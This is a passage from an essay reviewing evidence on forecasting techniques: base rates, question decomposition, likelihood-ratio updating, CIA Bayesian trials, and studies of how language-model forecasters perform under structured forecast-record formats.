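People who look up base rates probably also read more news, update more carefully and understand probability better. Any of these differences could make them more accurate even if the base rates contributed nothing. In the 2019 sample, use of reference classes had a correlation above 0.7 with the length of the explanation, and length could reflect effort. Use of reference classes predicted accuracy somewhat better than length did, so effort measured by word count doesn't fully explain its link to accuracy, but nobody measured the other differences well enough to rule them out.

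The manuscript's own regressions give another reason for doubt. They estimate how four conditions changed the use of reference classes, holding explanation length constant, and how the same conditions changed accuracy, measured in standard deviations.

| Condition | Reference-class score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Working in a team | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Being a superforecaster | +0.02 | +0.23 |
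| Grading on process | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Accuracy gains differed almost sixfold between conditions that increased the use of reference classes equally. If reference classes were the main source of accuracy, the gains should have been similar. The scores are rounded, which could hide some differences, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

Of the experimental conditions, grading on process comes closest to requiring a forecast record. The project told forecasters in this condition that it would judge them on how well their explanations followed the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines. They wrote about 21 more words per explanation and mentioned reference classes more, but their forecasts barely improved. Some may have back-solved, settling on a number first and then adding a reference class to please the graders.

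Randomly assigning the training avoids the problem that better forecasters might choose to use base rates, but the training taught several lessons together. In the first year, scenario training helped people working alone as much as probability training did, even though reference classes were taught in the probability training. Across a larger group that included teams, Mellers and colleagues found probability training somewhat better. Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that the other principles played no role. A cleaner experiment would teach only base rates to a random half of the forecasters and keep everything else the same.

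Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, is more confident about the outside view. Part of his case comes from Tetlock's earlier tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003 and in which formal models and simple trend extrapolations beat every group of experts. This result doesn't have the same confounding problem, because intelligence and effort can't explain a formula's success. It shows that predictions from past data can beat expert judgment, but extending one country's trend is different from counting outcomes across a reference class.

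### Breaking a question into parts

Forecasters can also divide the question itself into quantities that are easier to estimate. The superforecasting literature calls this Fermi estimation, which Kokotajlo's summary of Tetlock's advice describes as breaking a seemingly intractable problem into tractable parts. No letter in CHAMPS KNOW stands for it, so the evidence for it comes mostly from older experiments.

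Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Half the students answered directly. The other half estimated quantities from which the answer could be calculated, six of them for the film question. A student might guess that there were 200 million people in families of four, which makes 50 million families. If 80% of families had a camera, a quarter of those had a Polaroid, each owner used six packs and 80% of the packs were colour, the answer would be 48 million packs. The true figure was 51 million.

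The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low both count as 10. In one group, the median error on the film question was 21 when students answered directly and 2.1 when they answered in parts. Across five questions and three groups of students, decomposition was significantly better in 9 of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It helped most on the questions students knew least about, and hardly at all on the number of American families, which most could already estimate well.

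The researchers had written the breakdowns. In a small side test, 11 students who devised their own did worse than 11 who received one, though the difference was not statistically significant. An AI forecaster usually has to devise its own breakdown, so the main results may overstate how much the method would help it.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that breaking up a question can also do harm. They gave 280 people ten questions, again comparing direct answers with answers in parts. These are six of the results, with average error ratios:

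| Quantity | True value | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, but increased it on three of the four with small answers. The median gain on the large quantities was about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error ratio by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly twentyfold, but they subtracted the ratios, which is not what "fold" normally means.

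The question about immigrants shows how decomposition can fail. People typically misjudged the first part, the population of the United States, by a factor of two, and the other parts were no easier to estimate than the answer. Participants in an experiment by Henrion, Fischer and Mullin said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, but an estimate can feel easier without being more accurate.

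These results apply only loosely to probabilities, which are never in the millions. By analogy, decomposition might help with very small probabilities, such as the chance that a given American will die of botulism next year, which MacGregor and Armstrong put at one in 100 million. For a bill with about a 30% chance of passing, the experiments give little reason to expect decomposition to help.

### Decomposing probabilities and forecasts

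A few researchers have tested decomposition on probabilities directly. In one version, the forecaster picks a related event and estimates the probability of the main event with and without it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hospital association drops its opposition to the price bill, and the bill has a 60% chance of passing if it does and 20% if it doesn't. The overall probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 32%.

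*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) compared probabilities calculated from their parts with direct answers in two experiments. Business students assessed 32 general-knowledge questions twice. The calculated probabilities changed less between the two rounds and were more accurate. But another experiment, on forecasts of compound events, found that probabilities calculated from the parts were no better calibrated than probabilities people gave for the whole.

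*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an essay, points out that few studies have compared decomposed forecasts with a control group. The exception most relevant to a forecast record is an experiment by Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson. Participants forecast a series of numbers that several special events had disturbed at once. They did better when they had to estimate each event's effect separately than when they estimated the combined effect. Estimating the effects separately closely resembles starting from a baseline and listing adjustments, though participants predicted a quantity rather than a probability.

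### When errors cancel and when they compound

Whether decomposition helps depends on how large the errors in the parts are and whether they are in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong give the simplest case, in which two factors are each 20% too high and their product is therefore 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low.

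The same happens in a forecast record. Suppose the correct figures for the hospital bill are base-rate odds of 0.25 and a multiplier of 2 for the chair's support, which give odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%.

- If both are 20% too high, the odds are 0.30 × 2.4 = 0.72, or 42%.
- If the base-rate odds are 20% too high and the multiplier is 20% too low, the odds are 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48, or 32%.

The difference between errors that go in the same direction and independent errors grows with the number of parts. When four factors are each off by a factor of 1.5, the product is about five times too high if all four are too high. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the typical error is a factor of about 2.25. Four such guesses are much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of 90, but worse than one that is off by a factor of 1.2. Errors tend to go in the same direction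 when the parts share a source, for example when one enthusiastic news article influences every adjustment.

Errors combine differently when the parts are added, as in the calculation with the hospital association. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) uses a mathematical model rather than an experiment to derive a formula for the random error in such estimates from the properties of the parts.

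In the hospital bill example, suppose that each probability the forecaster gives would vary by about 10 points if someone asked again, and that these variations are independent. The calculated 32% would then vary by about 9 points, slightly less than a direct answer. But decomposition would make the forecast slightly less reliable if the bill had a 90% chance without the association's opposition and a 10% chance with it. The result, now 34%, would vary by about 11 points, because an error in the 30% estimate for the association would matter much more.

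### Accuracy and checking

MacGregor and Armstrong mention a misprint that shows how decomposition could help a reader catch an error. One of the 1975 questions asked how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent in for a chewing-gum contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the published paper gave 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure unquestioned. Dividing by the number of students would have exposed the mistake. If 300,000 had taken part, each would have written more than 220,000 cards by hand.

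None of these researchers designed an experiment to test that benefit. They measured how accurate the estimates were and, in some cases, how consistent or confident people were. The Good Judgment Project graded some explanations, but on how well they followed the guidelines of its own course. To test whether a written decomposition makes a forecast easier to check, researchers would have to plant errors in forecasts, give some readers a forecast record and others a narrative forecast, and count the errors each group found.

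## Stating adjustments and combining them with the base rate

The forecast record for the hospital bill doubled the odds of passage because the committee chair was a co-sponsor. Multiplying the odds in this way follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of an event in the light of some evidence. With "|" standing for "given", the rule has one version for the event and one for its absence:

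- P(event | evidence) = P(evidence | event) × P(event) ÷ P(evidence)
- P(no event | evidence) = P(evidence | no event) × P(no event) ÷ P(evidence)

Dividing one by the other removes P(evidence), which forecasters can rarely estimate:

odds after the evidence = odds before × [P(evidence | event) ÷ P(evidence | no event)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio (LR). With several pieces of evidence, the forecaster repeats the step, starting each time from the odds reached so far:

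final odds = baseline odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Strictly, forecasters should judge each ratio given the earlier evidence. They usually judge each one on its own, which is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. In the hospital bill example, bills with the chair's support would have to get a committee hearing as often as other bills, both among bills that pass and among bills that fail.

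Evidence can be correlated and still meet this condition. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) gives the example of Russia cancelling all army leave and recalling its diplomats from the United States. If these events tend to occur together only because both precede a war, a forecaster can multiply their ratios. Another example in the paper does not meet the condition. A murder suspect is left-handed, and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Neither fact means much alone, but together they count for far more than the product of their separate ratios, because left-handed people find it easier to strike from the left.

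Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Six experimenters on Edwards's project tried to estimate how probable each of 777 invented intelligence reports would be under various hypotheses about war and peace, but they couldn't, because irrelevant details changed the answers. For example, a report that a cake at a diplomatic reception had candied edelweiss on it is less probable than a report that it had candied flowers, whether or not a war is coming. Asking how many times more probable the report would be before a war than in peacetime avoids this problem, because the detail lowers both probabilities by the same factor.

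The absence of a fact can also be evidence. In the earlier example, committee chairs had co-sponsored 40% of the bills that passed and 20% of those that failed. If the chair has not co-sponsored the present bill, the ratio is 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75, and the forecast falls from 20% to 16%. If the forecaster is unsure whether the chair is a co-sponsor, the forecast is the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. At 70% confidence that the chair is a co-sponsor, this gives 0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 16% = 28%.

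### Adding points and multiplying odds

People often state adjustments in percentage points instead, such as "plus 5 points for the chair's support". The table compares adding 5 points with doubling the odds.

| Starting probability | After adding 5 points | Odds multiplier that this implies | After doubling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 3.7 | 3.9% |
| 20% | 25% | 1.3 | 33% |
| 50% | 55% | 1.2 | 67% |
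| 90% | 95% | 2.1 | 95% |
| 97% | 102% | impossible | 98.5% |

Adding percentage points can push a forecast above 100% or below 0%, which multiplying the odds never does. Adding the same number of points to every forecast also treats strong and weak evidence as the same, because a 5-point increase requires much stronger evidence when the starting probability is low. Moving from 2% to 7% takes evidence that is 3.7 times more probable if the event will happen than if it won't, while moving from 50% to 55% takes evidence that is only 1.2 times more probable.

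A record can still give each adjustment's effect in percentage points, as long as readers know that the figure depends on the order of the adjustments. If two equally strong facts each double the odds, starting from a probability of 20%, the first adds 13 points and the second adds 17. Using natural log odds avoids this problem because multiplication becomes addition, so every doubling adds 0.69 whatever the current forecast.

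### Double counting and its remedies

Suppose a bill has a baseline of 10%, or odds of 1/9, and two newspapers report that the hospital association is about to drop its opposition. If the forecaster thinks each report triples the odds, they become 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, a probability of 50%. But if both newspapers got the story from the same lobbyist, the second report adds no evidence, so the odds should be 1/9 × 3 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

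The remedy here is to merge the two reports into one adjustment. Merging works well when one fact repeats another, but often the overlap is only partial. Suppose 60% of the bills that passed had hearings, compared with 30% of those that failed, so a hearing seems to deserve a multiplier of 2. Combined with the chair's support, that would take the hospital bill to 50%. But suppose that among bills a chair co-sponsored, 9 of the 12 that passed had a hearing, as did 12 of the 24 that failed. The multiplier is then 75% ÷ 50% = 1.5, and the forecast is 43%. This matches a direct count, since 9 of the 21 bills with both features passed. Without such counts, the forecaster has to judge how surprising the hearing would be to someone who already knew about the chair's support.

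The forecaster should also check whether the baseline already accounts for the fact. A market price reflects what traders knew, so if the baseline comes from one, last week's news probably deserves a multiplier close to 1. In AuditForecast, Cao and colleagues have the agent check each factor against the baseline, then merge, revise or drop factors that share a cause.

When nobody can untangle the overlaps, a forecaster can shrink all the adjustments together by multiplying the sum of the log ratios by a factor *k* between 0 and 1:

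final log odds = baseline log odds + *k* × (log LR₁ + … + log LRₙ)

With the two newspaper reports, a *k* of 0.5 gives 25%, which is right if one report merely repeats the other. A *k* of 0.75 gives 37%. Testing different values on past forecasts with known outcomes can show which works best.

Shrinking is cruder than merging because it also weakens independent evidence. Suppose an unrelated fact, such as a crowded calendar, deserves a multiplier of 1/3. The lobbyist's story and the calendar should then cancel, leaving the forecast at 10%. Multiplying all three ratios gives 25%, and shrinking with a *k* of 0.5 gives 16%, which is still too high. It makes sense to merge the obvious duplicates first and shrink only what remains.

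### Probabilistic Information Processing

The idea that one party should judge the evidence and another should combine it comes from Edwards, who proposed Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP) in the early 1960s. In a PIP system, people estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and a computer combines the ratios with Bayes' rule (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968, *Probabilistic information processing systems*). Edwards had in mind military warning systems, where a few officers might have to interpret hundreds of radar returns and agents' reports.

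Edwards brought in a computer because people revise their opinions too little. In one experiment, he and Lawrence Phillips showed people bags of poker chips, some 60% blue and 40% red, and the others the reverse. The experimenters drew chips from a randomly chosen bag, and the participants judged which kind it was. When one colour was ahead by 25 chips, the correct probability was above 99.99%, but people said 80–90%. In another experiment, participants saw all the numbers that Bayes' rule requires and still fell far short of the right answer. Edwards concluded that once the likelihoods are available, only arithmetic remains, and people should leave it to a machine when one is available.

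The main test of PIP used a simplified world set in an imaginary 1975. Edwards's team trained 34 students in its history and politics for about 16 hours, then gave them 18 scenarios of 60 reports each. After every report, the students compared each of five possible wars with continued peace, starting from odds of 5:1 in favour of peace. One group judged only likelihood ratios, and a computer multiplied them. The other three groups combined the evidence themselves, one by revising running odds, one by stating probabilities, and one by pricing an insurance policy against each war.

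The instructions to the PIP group would work as a prompt for a language model. Students first decided whether the report was more likely to appear before the war in question or in peacetime, and then how many times more likely. They had to ignore how probable the war was. The trainers warned them that most reports mean nothing and that even a ratio of 2 is rare.

All four groups broadly agreed on which scenarios pointed to war, with correlations of at least 0.85 between PIP's final odds and those of each other group. But PIP's odds varied much more between scenarios. On a logarithmic scale, the final odds of the most responsive competing group changed by only 0.42 for each unit of change in PIP's, so a hundredfold difference between two scenarios in PIP's odds corresponded to about a sevenfold difference in that group's.

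Edwards called PIP at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor because it moved the odds further. The scenarios were fictional and had no known correct odds, so this doesn't show that PIP was more accurate. The PIP group also leaned toward peace. In scenarios that left the probability group at its starting odds of 5:1 for peace, the PIP group stood at about 33:1. A bias of only 3% in each ratio would produce that gap over 60 reports, and Edwards couldn't tell which group was closer to the truth.

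In a smaller laboratory experiment, where the correct answers could be calculated, PIP did much better than people who estimated the odds themselves. Its results were roughly comparable to the correct ones, sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. Another experiment supported hiding the running odds from the people who judge the ratios, since they might otherwise follow the trend instead of reading the evidence. Chen and colleagues' system also hides the running odds from its language model.

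### Trials at the CIA

The CIA began studying these methods in 1967. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick described an early experiment in applying them to intelligence estimates and saw "a disciplinary potential" in it. Two years later, analysts tried the method on a current question.

In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union might soon attack China. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how six senior analysts followed the question through September. Their first estimates of the probability of an attack within the month ranged from 20% to 85%. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced it, including things that hadn't happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates, such as one analyst's "diplomatic probe" and another's "war-related contact",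 which were the same event. Each analyst then judged whether each event had really occurred, and how probable it would be with and without an attack coming. A version of Bayes' rule turned these judgments into a second estimate.

The calculated probability stayed below the intuitive one throughout for five of the six analysts, and above it for the sixth, who had started at 85%. No attack came, but this is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because all six were forecasting the same event and any method that lowered the estimates would have looked good.

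The trial's stronger result was to show where analysts disagreed. Before it, analysts accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because no one had recorded which facts each analyst had considered. The listed judgments showed that Analyst B thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking in September was irrelevant, while Analyst E took it as a strong sign that there would be no war. Fisk concluded that the method might not improve forecasts but worked as "a kind of accounting system", which is also the main reason to keep a forecast record.

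From 1974 to 1976, the CIA used the method in regular reports on possible hostilities in Vietnam, between the Soviet Union and China, and in the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* works through one piece of evidence, a statement by Israel's finance minister that the economy was in a state of war and scarcity. An analyst who put the chance of an Israeli attack on Syria at 10% might judge the statement 99% likely if Israel was planning an attack and 80% likely if it wasn't. The ratio of those two probabilities, 1.24, raises the forecast to 12%.

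Even with updates that small, eleven such remarks would take the forecast from 10% to 54% if each were counted as independent evidence. That would be a serious mistake, because ministers in one government tend to repeat the same line.

Schweitzer also reported that analysts had a slight tendency to manipulate their judgments when they disliked where the result was heading, so the reports did not identify individuals on the main questions. This back-solving happened even though a formula combined the judgments. Readers liked the reports, but Schweitzer suspected this was more because of their short lists of evidence and clear charts than because the method was valid.

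### How well language models update unaided

A language model can judge the evidence, combine the judgments, or do both. Several studies have tested whether models can combine judgments without help, and the results depend heavily on whether the models can work through the calculation before answering.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had been trained only to continue text. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to particular words, rather than asking it to state probabilities. In one example, the speaker in the text expresses a preference for "social observers" and then names a favourite author. The researchers measured how far that remark shifted the model's odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. They compared this with the shift that Bayes' rule required, given the probability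 the model assigned to the remark after each author's name.

Across 6,460 such comparisons, every model updated too little. Among the models with listed figures, the log odds shifted by 0.30 to 0.48 times the required amount. At 0.48, evidence that should raise a forecast from 10% to 50% raises it only to 24%. Even the best of these models moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Consistency rose steeply with model size, with a correlation of 0.91 between a model's score and the logarithm of its number of parameters. However, the largest model had only about 15 billion parameters. Imran and colleagues also suspect that the unusual wording of the evidence explains part of the shortfall.

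*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state a prior, the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't, and a final estimate. It then compared each final estimate with the one that followed from the model's other answers. Some models updated too little and others too much. Adding the user's opinion to the prompt also shifted the models' answers more than adding a third party's did, and usually made the errors worse in models that already updated too much.

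Newer models do much better if they can reason first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds in which a model had to identify a protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt supplied the prior probabilities and the exact chance of every result, so there was one right answer. Without reasoning, five open models ended up giving the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it got almost exactly the right probabilities. Their remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors, and they often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of words.

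A harder version required a simulation to find the likelihoods. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but without a code tool it made up simulation results or used rough approximations. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested how much weight models give to the base rate. Each problem in his main experiment stated a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and the accuracy of a test that had come back positive. If the test detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the right answers are 8%, 50% and 79%. Jhang plotted the log odds of the models' answers against the log odds of the base rates. Bayes' rule gives a slope of 1, and a model that neglects base rates would have a flatter slope.

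The slopes were close to 1 and the errors small in all six configurations, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a small open model, Qwen3-8B, without reasoning. The size of the errors matters because a model that ignored the test and repeated the base rate would also have a slope of 1. The models could write text before their final line, so some may have done the calculation there.

Models did worse in a follow-up that put the numbers into short stories. Four models without reasoning missed the right answer by 11 to 26 points on average when they gave a single estimate, while a reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, missed by 0.07 points. (These averages cover several answer scales, including an odd one from 0 to 7.)

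Jhang also had the models write three lines giving a prior, a shift for the evidence and a final estimate. This format, which resembles a small forecast record, increased the error in three of the four non-reasoning models. GPT-4o-mini's error rose from 16 points to 25, while the fourth model's fell from 24 to 17. In a later experiment, a plain request to show the arithmetic cut the average error from 5.05 points to 0.76. Naming the parts of an update evidently doesn't help much if the model still guesses the total.

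### Letting code do the multiplication

Filbry and colleagues argue that reasoning models may no longer need software that forces them to update by the rules of probability. In a guessing game, models that did the whole update themselves performed about as well as models that used such software. If accuracy is the only goal, there is now little reason to have software do the multiplication for a good reasoning model.

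The case for auditing is still strong, and even Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the model's current probabilities so that people can inspect them. Code guarantees that the final number follows from the stated parts, and it takes very little compute. But their protein experiment supplied every likelihood, whereas a forecaster has to judge how much a co-sponsor or a newspaper report should change the estimate, and correct arithmetic doesn't improve that judgment.

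Exact multiplication can make a forecast worse. Suppose five facts each deserve a multiplier of 1.2, but the model gives each of them 1.5. With a base rate of 20%, multiplying in code gives 65%, when the right answer is 38%. A model that combined the same multipliers in its head, and moved only 0.48 times as far as it should in log odds, would say 40%, because the small update would offset most of the exaggeration in its multipliers. Anyone who switches from a model's own totals to computed ones should expect more extreme forecasts and check more carefully for double counting.

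Hiding the running total while the model judges each ratio makes back-solving harder, but using a separate conversation for each ratio can produce judgments that don't fit together. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for related probabilities, such as the chances that a film's review score will pass various thresholds. In separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases for nearly every model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of cases and a Gemma model in one case out of 30.

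A sensible compromise is to ask the model about both outcomes in the same conversation, hide the running total, and group evidence that likely comes from the same source. The two newspaper stories about the hospital association then go into one prompt that asks for a single multiplier, because a model given only the second story can't detect that it repeats the first.

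## How the required format affects the accuracy of AI forecasters

A forecast record is easier to audit than a narrative forecast, but having to write one may change the probability a model gives. Researchers have tested this by adding a few sentences to a prompt and by building agents around a fixed format, and their results conflict.

### Adding instructions to a prompt

Schoenegger and colleagues gave four 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 yes-or-no questions about December 2024. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and on data series such as share prices and temperatures. The models could not search the web. With the control prompt, they only had to give a probability. Each of 37 other prompts added one idea. With "Base rate first", for example, the models had to give the historical frequency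 of similar events and then adjust it to fit the case.

The table shows how some of these prompts changed the Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement. Asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts tested.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 | −0.019* |
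| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Break the question into parts | +0.008 | +0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

The two analyses give different results on base rates. The main one accounts for the same questions and models recurring throughout the data, while the simpler one treats the roughly 390 forecasts per prompt as independent, which can overstate certainty. The independence assumption doesn't explain the different results, though, because the standard error for "base rate first" works out to about 0.005 in both analyses.

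The estimates differ by about 0.005 for nearly every prompt. The 37 estimates in the main analysis also add up to almost exactly zero, as they would if the software had compared each prompt with the average of all 37 instead of with the control. Most prompts helped a little, so the average is harder to beat than the control. The main analysis also seems to have corrected for multiple testing twice, but "base rate first" would have fallen short of significance even with a single correction.

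Asking for a base rate probably helped these models slightly, compared with a bare request for a number, but I doubt that much of the improvement came from the base rate itself. Telling a model to repeat the question before answering improved the score by 0.011 in the simpler analysis, and asking for pros and cons improved it by 0.014, so most of the benefit may have come from writing something before the answer.

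The Bayesian prompt told models to start with a prior and produce a new estimate after each piece of information. The models had no search tool, so they couldn't look up new information. Their forecasts were on average 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 under the control prompt, so they may have become more confident without learning anything. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without being able to do it.

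A second study added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested longer prompts. Only one prompt had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023. (The simpler analysis put the increase at 0.016, which was not significant after correction.) That prompt, written by superforecasters, asked for the odds of the event, then for two or three related statements and the event's odds if each were true, and then for final odds. For the hospital bill, a model might say how likely the bill is to pass if the hospital association drops its opposition. But the prompt didn't ask how likely the association is to drop it, so the final odds can't be calculated from the earlier answers.

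All six models are now about two years old. Newer reasoning models make far fewer mistakes in updating when given all the numbers, so the harm from the Bayesian prompt may not apply to them.

### AuditForecast's format

AuditForecast, the system from Cao and colleagues that supplied several earlier examples, asks for much more than an extra sentence. Its prompt takes an agent with a search engine and a code tool through these steps:

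1. Run a light search to establish the current situation and the deadline.
2. Decide whether a quantitative model fits the question. If one does, record the model, its inputs and its assumptions, search for those inputs, and compute the baseline in code.
3. Ask what the baseline leaves out, and search for evidence on each candidate factor.
4. Check each factor for double counting, both against the baseline (the scope check) and against the other factors (the independence check).
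5. Give each remaining factor an odds multiplier.
6. Combine the baseline and the multipliers in code.

The agent must return its answer in fixed fields. The fields for the whole forecast are a summary of the search, the reasoning behind the baseline, the baseline as a probability and as odds, the calculation, and the final probability. Each adjustment has five more fields: its name, why the baseline doesn't cover it, the evidence, an assessment of the evidence, and the multiplier. The agent must fill in every field, but the format can't ensure that it does the steps in order.

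Cao and colleagues tested the system on live questions that resolved in April and May 2026, each within a week of the forecast. They compared it with a narrative agent that used the same model and could also search the web, and with the market price when the agent made its forecast. These are the Brier scores on two prediction markets:

| Model | Market | Narrative agent | Market price | AuditForecast |
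|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Polymarket | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kalshi | 0.103 | 0.106 | 0.087 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Polymarket | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Kalshi | 0.128 | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Polymarket | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.142 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Kalshi | 0.170 | 0.117 | 0.128 |

AuditForecast beat the narrative agent in every row of the table. It beat the market price with all three models on Polymarket, but only with GPT-5.4 on Kalshi. On 142 Polymarket questions, it also beat three "deep research" agents that read far more pages, and it cost less per question. In a test on 90 questions, the narrative agent became much less accurate when GPT-5.4 had a small reasoning budget, while AuditForecast mostly kept its accuracy. The fixed steps may replace some of the planning the model would otherwise have to do.

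These scores come without margins of error. The 831 questions put to GPT-5.4 also provide less information than 831 independent questions would, because many are about share prices in the same few weeks, and shares tend to rise and fall together.

The comparison also changes several things at once: the statistical baseline, the direction of the search, the checks and the multiplication. To separate them, Cao and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time on 37 Polymarket events:

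| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full AuditForecast | 0.0764 |
| Adds percentage points instead of multiplying odds | 0.0807 |
| Combines the factors in prose | 0.0815 |
| No scope check | 0.0817 |
| No independence check | 0.0824 |

The version that combines the factors in prose is the most useful comparison for anyone deciding whether to require a calculation, because it changes only the last step. The calculation improved the score by 0.0051, but with 37 events, a single forecast can produce a gap that large. For example, one version might have given 40% and the other 25% to an event that happened. The full version beat all four alternatives, but this is weaker evidence than four independent wins would be, because each alternative was compared with the same run of the full version. If that run was lucky, all four would look worse.

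### A running estimate without a calculation

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), gets good results from a record that contains no calculation. It works in up to ten steps. At each step, a language model picks an action, such as a web search, and updates a short summary with fixed fields: a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. The model must also explain why the probability changed, but it picks each new probability by judgment rather than calculating it with Bayes' rule. The system combines several independent runs into one forecast.

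Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which turns the Brier score into a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

On 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, the system scored 73.3, on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. A baseline without a language model, which used market prices where they existed and historical frequencies elsewhere, scored 69.9. Murphy ran these tests after the events and filtered the search results to keep out later information. A second model still flagged 1.5% of the results that passed the filters.

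Murphy then tested whether a formula would do better than the model's judgment. Gemini 3 Flash gave each batch of search results two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how typical the results would be if the event happens and one for how typical they would be if it doesn't. Murphy added 0.5 to both ratings, divided the first by the second and treated the result as a likelihood ratio. Ratings of 7 and 4, for instance, give 7.5 ÷ 4.5 = 1.67. To guard against double counting, he also multiplied the log ratios by a shrinkage factor. With the factor that worked best, 0.35, the ratio of 1.67 becomes 1.2 and moves a forecast of 20% to 23%.

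On 80 questions, with the same search results, the best version of the formula scored 65.7 and the model's running estimate scored 70.4. The corresponding Brier scores were 0.117 and 0.088, a much larger gap than in AuditForecast's ablation and in the opposite direction. The formula did worse even though Murphy chose its shrinkage factor on the same 80 questions, which gave it an advantage. The simplest version of the formula hardly improved on the starting probabilities, which scored 63.1.

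The running estimate is less transparent, though. One question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model went from 50% to 5%, then to 65% when it found the US president's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico. The estimate stayed there through seven more steps, then dropped to 28% as the model submitted its answer. The model made this last change after combining two things it already knew, not after finding a new search result. Together they suggested that the site's maps were static images and would take years to update. The site didn't show the name, so the change made the forecast more accurate (the average of the five runs was 57%). An auditor can see from the record when the estimate moved and the reason given, but not why that reason led to a drop of 37 points.

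### The effect of the summary

Murphy also tested the summary itself by comparing the full system with an agent that kept its search history but wrote no running summary.

| Model | Brier Index without summary | Change with summary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

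The summary helped both Gemini models but made no difference for GPT-5.4. However, the prompt for the agent without a summary also left out an instruction to form a base rate estimate first, so either the summary or the instruction could explain the gains.

Almost all the improvement came on questions from prediction markets, where the prompt included the market price. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 on these without the summary and 84.2 with it, while copying the market price would have scored 81.5. The typical spread between its separate runs also fell from 9 points to 3. Writing down a probability at every step may have stopped the model from drifting away from a good starting number whenever it read something striking.

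Ye and colleagues tested a similar idea over longer periods. Their agents forecast each event on several dates, either starting afresh or carrying over a notebook with their assessment, evidence and open questions. The notebook cut research costs by a median of 24%, but it improved the Brier scores of only 6 of 12 models. That fits Murphy's finding that the benefit depends on the model.

### Why explicit calculation helped in one system and hurt in another

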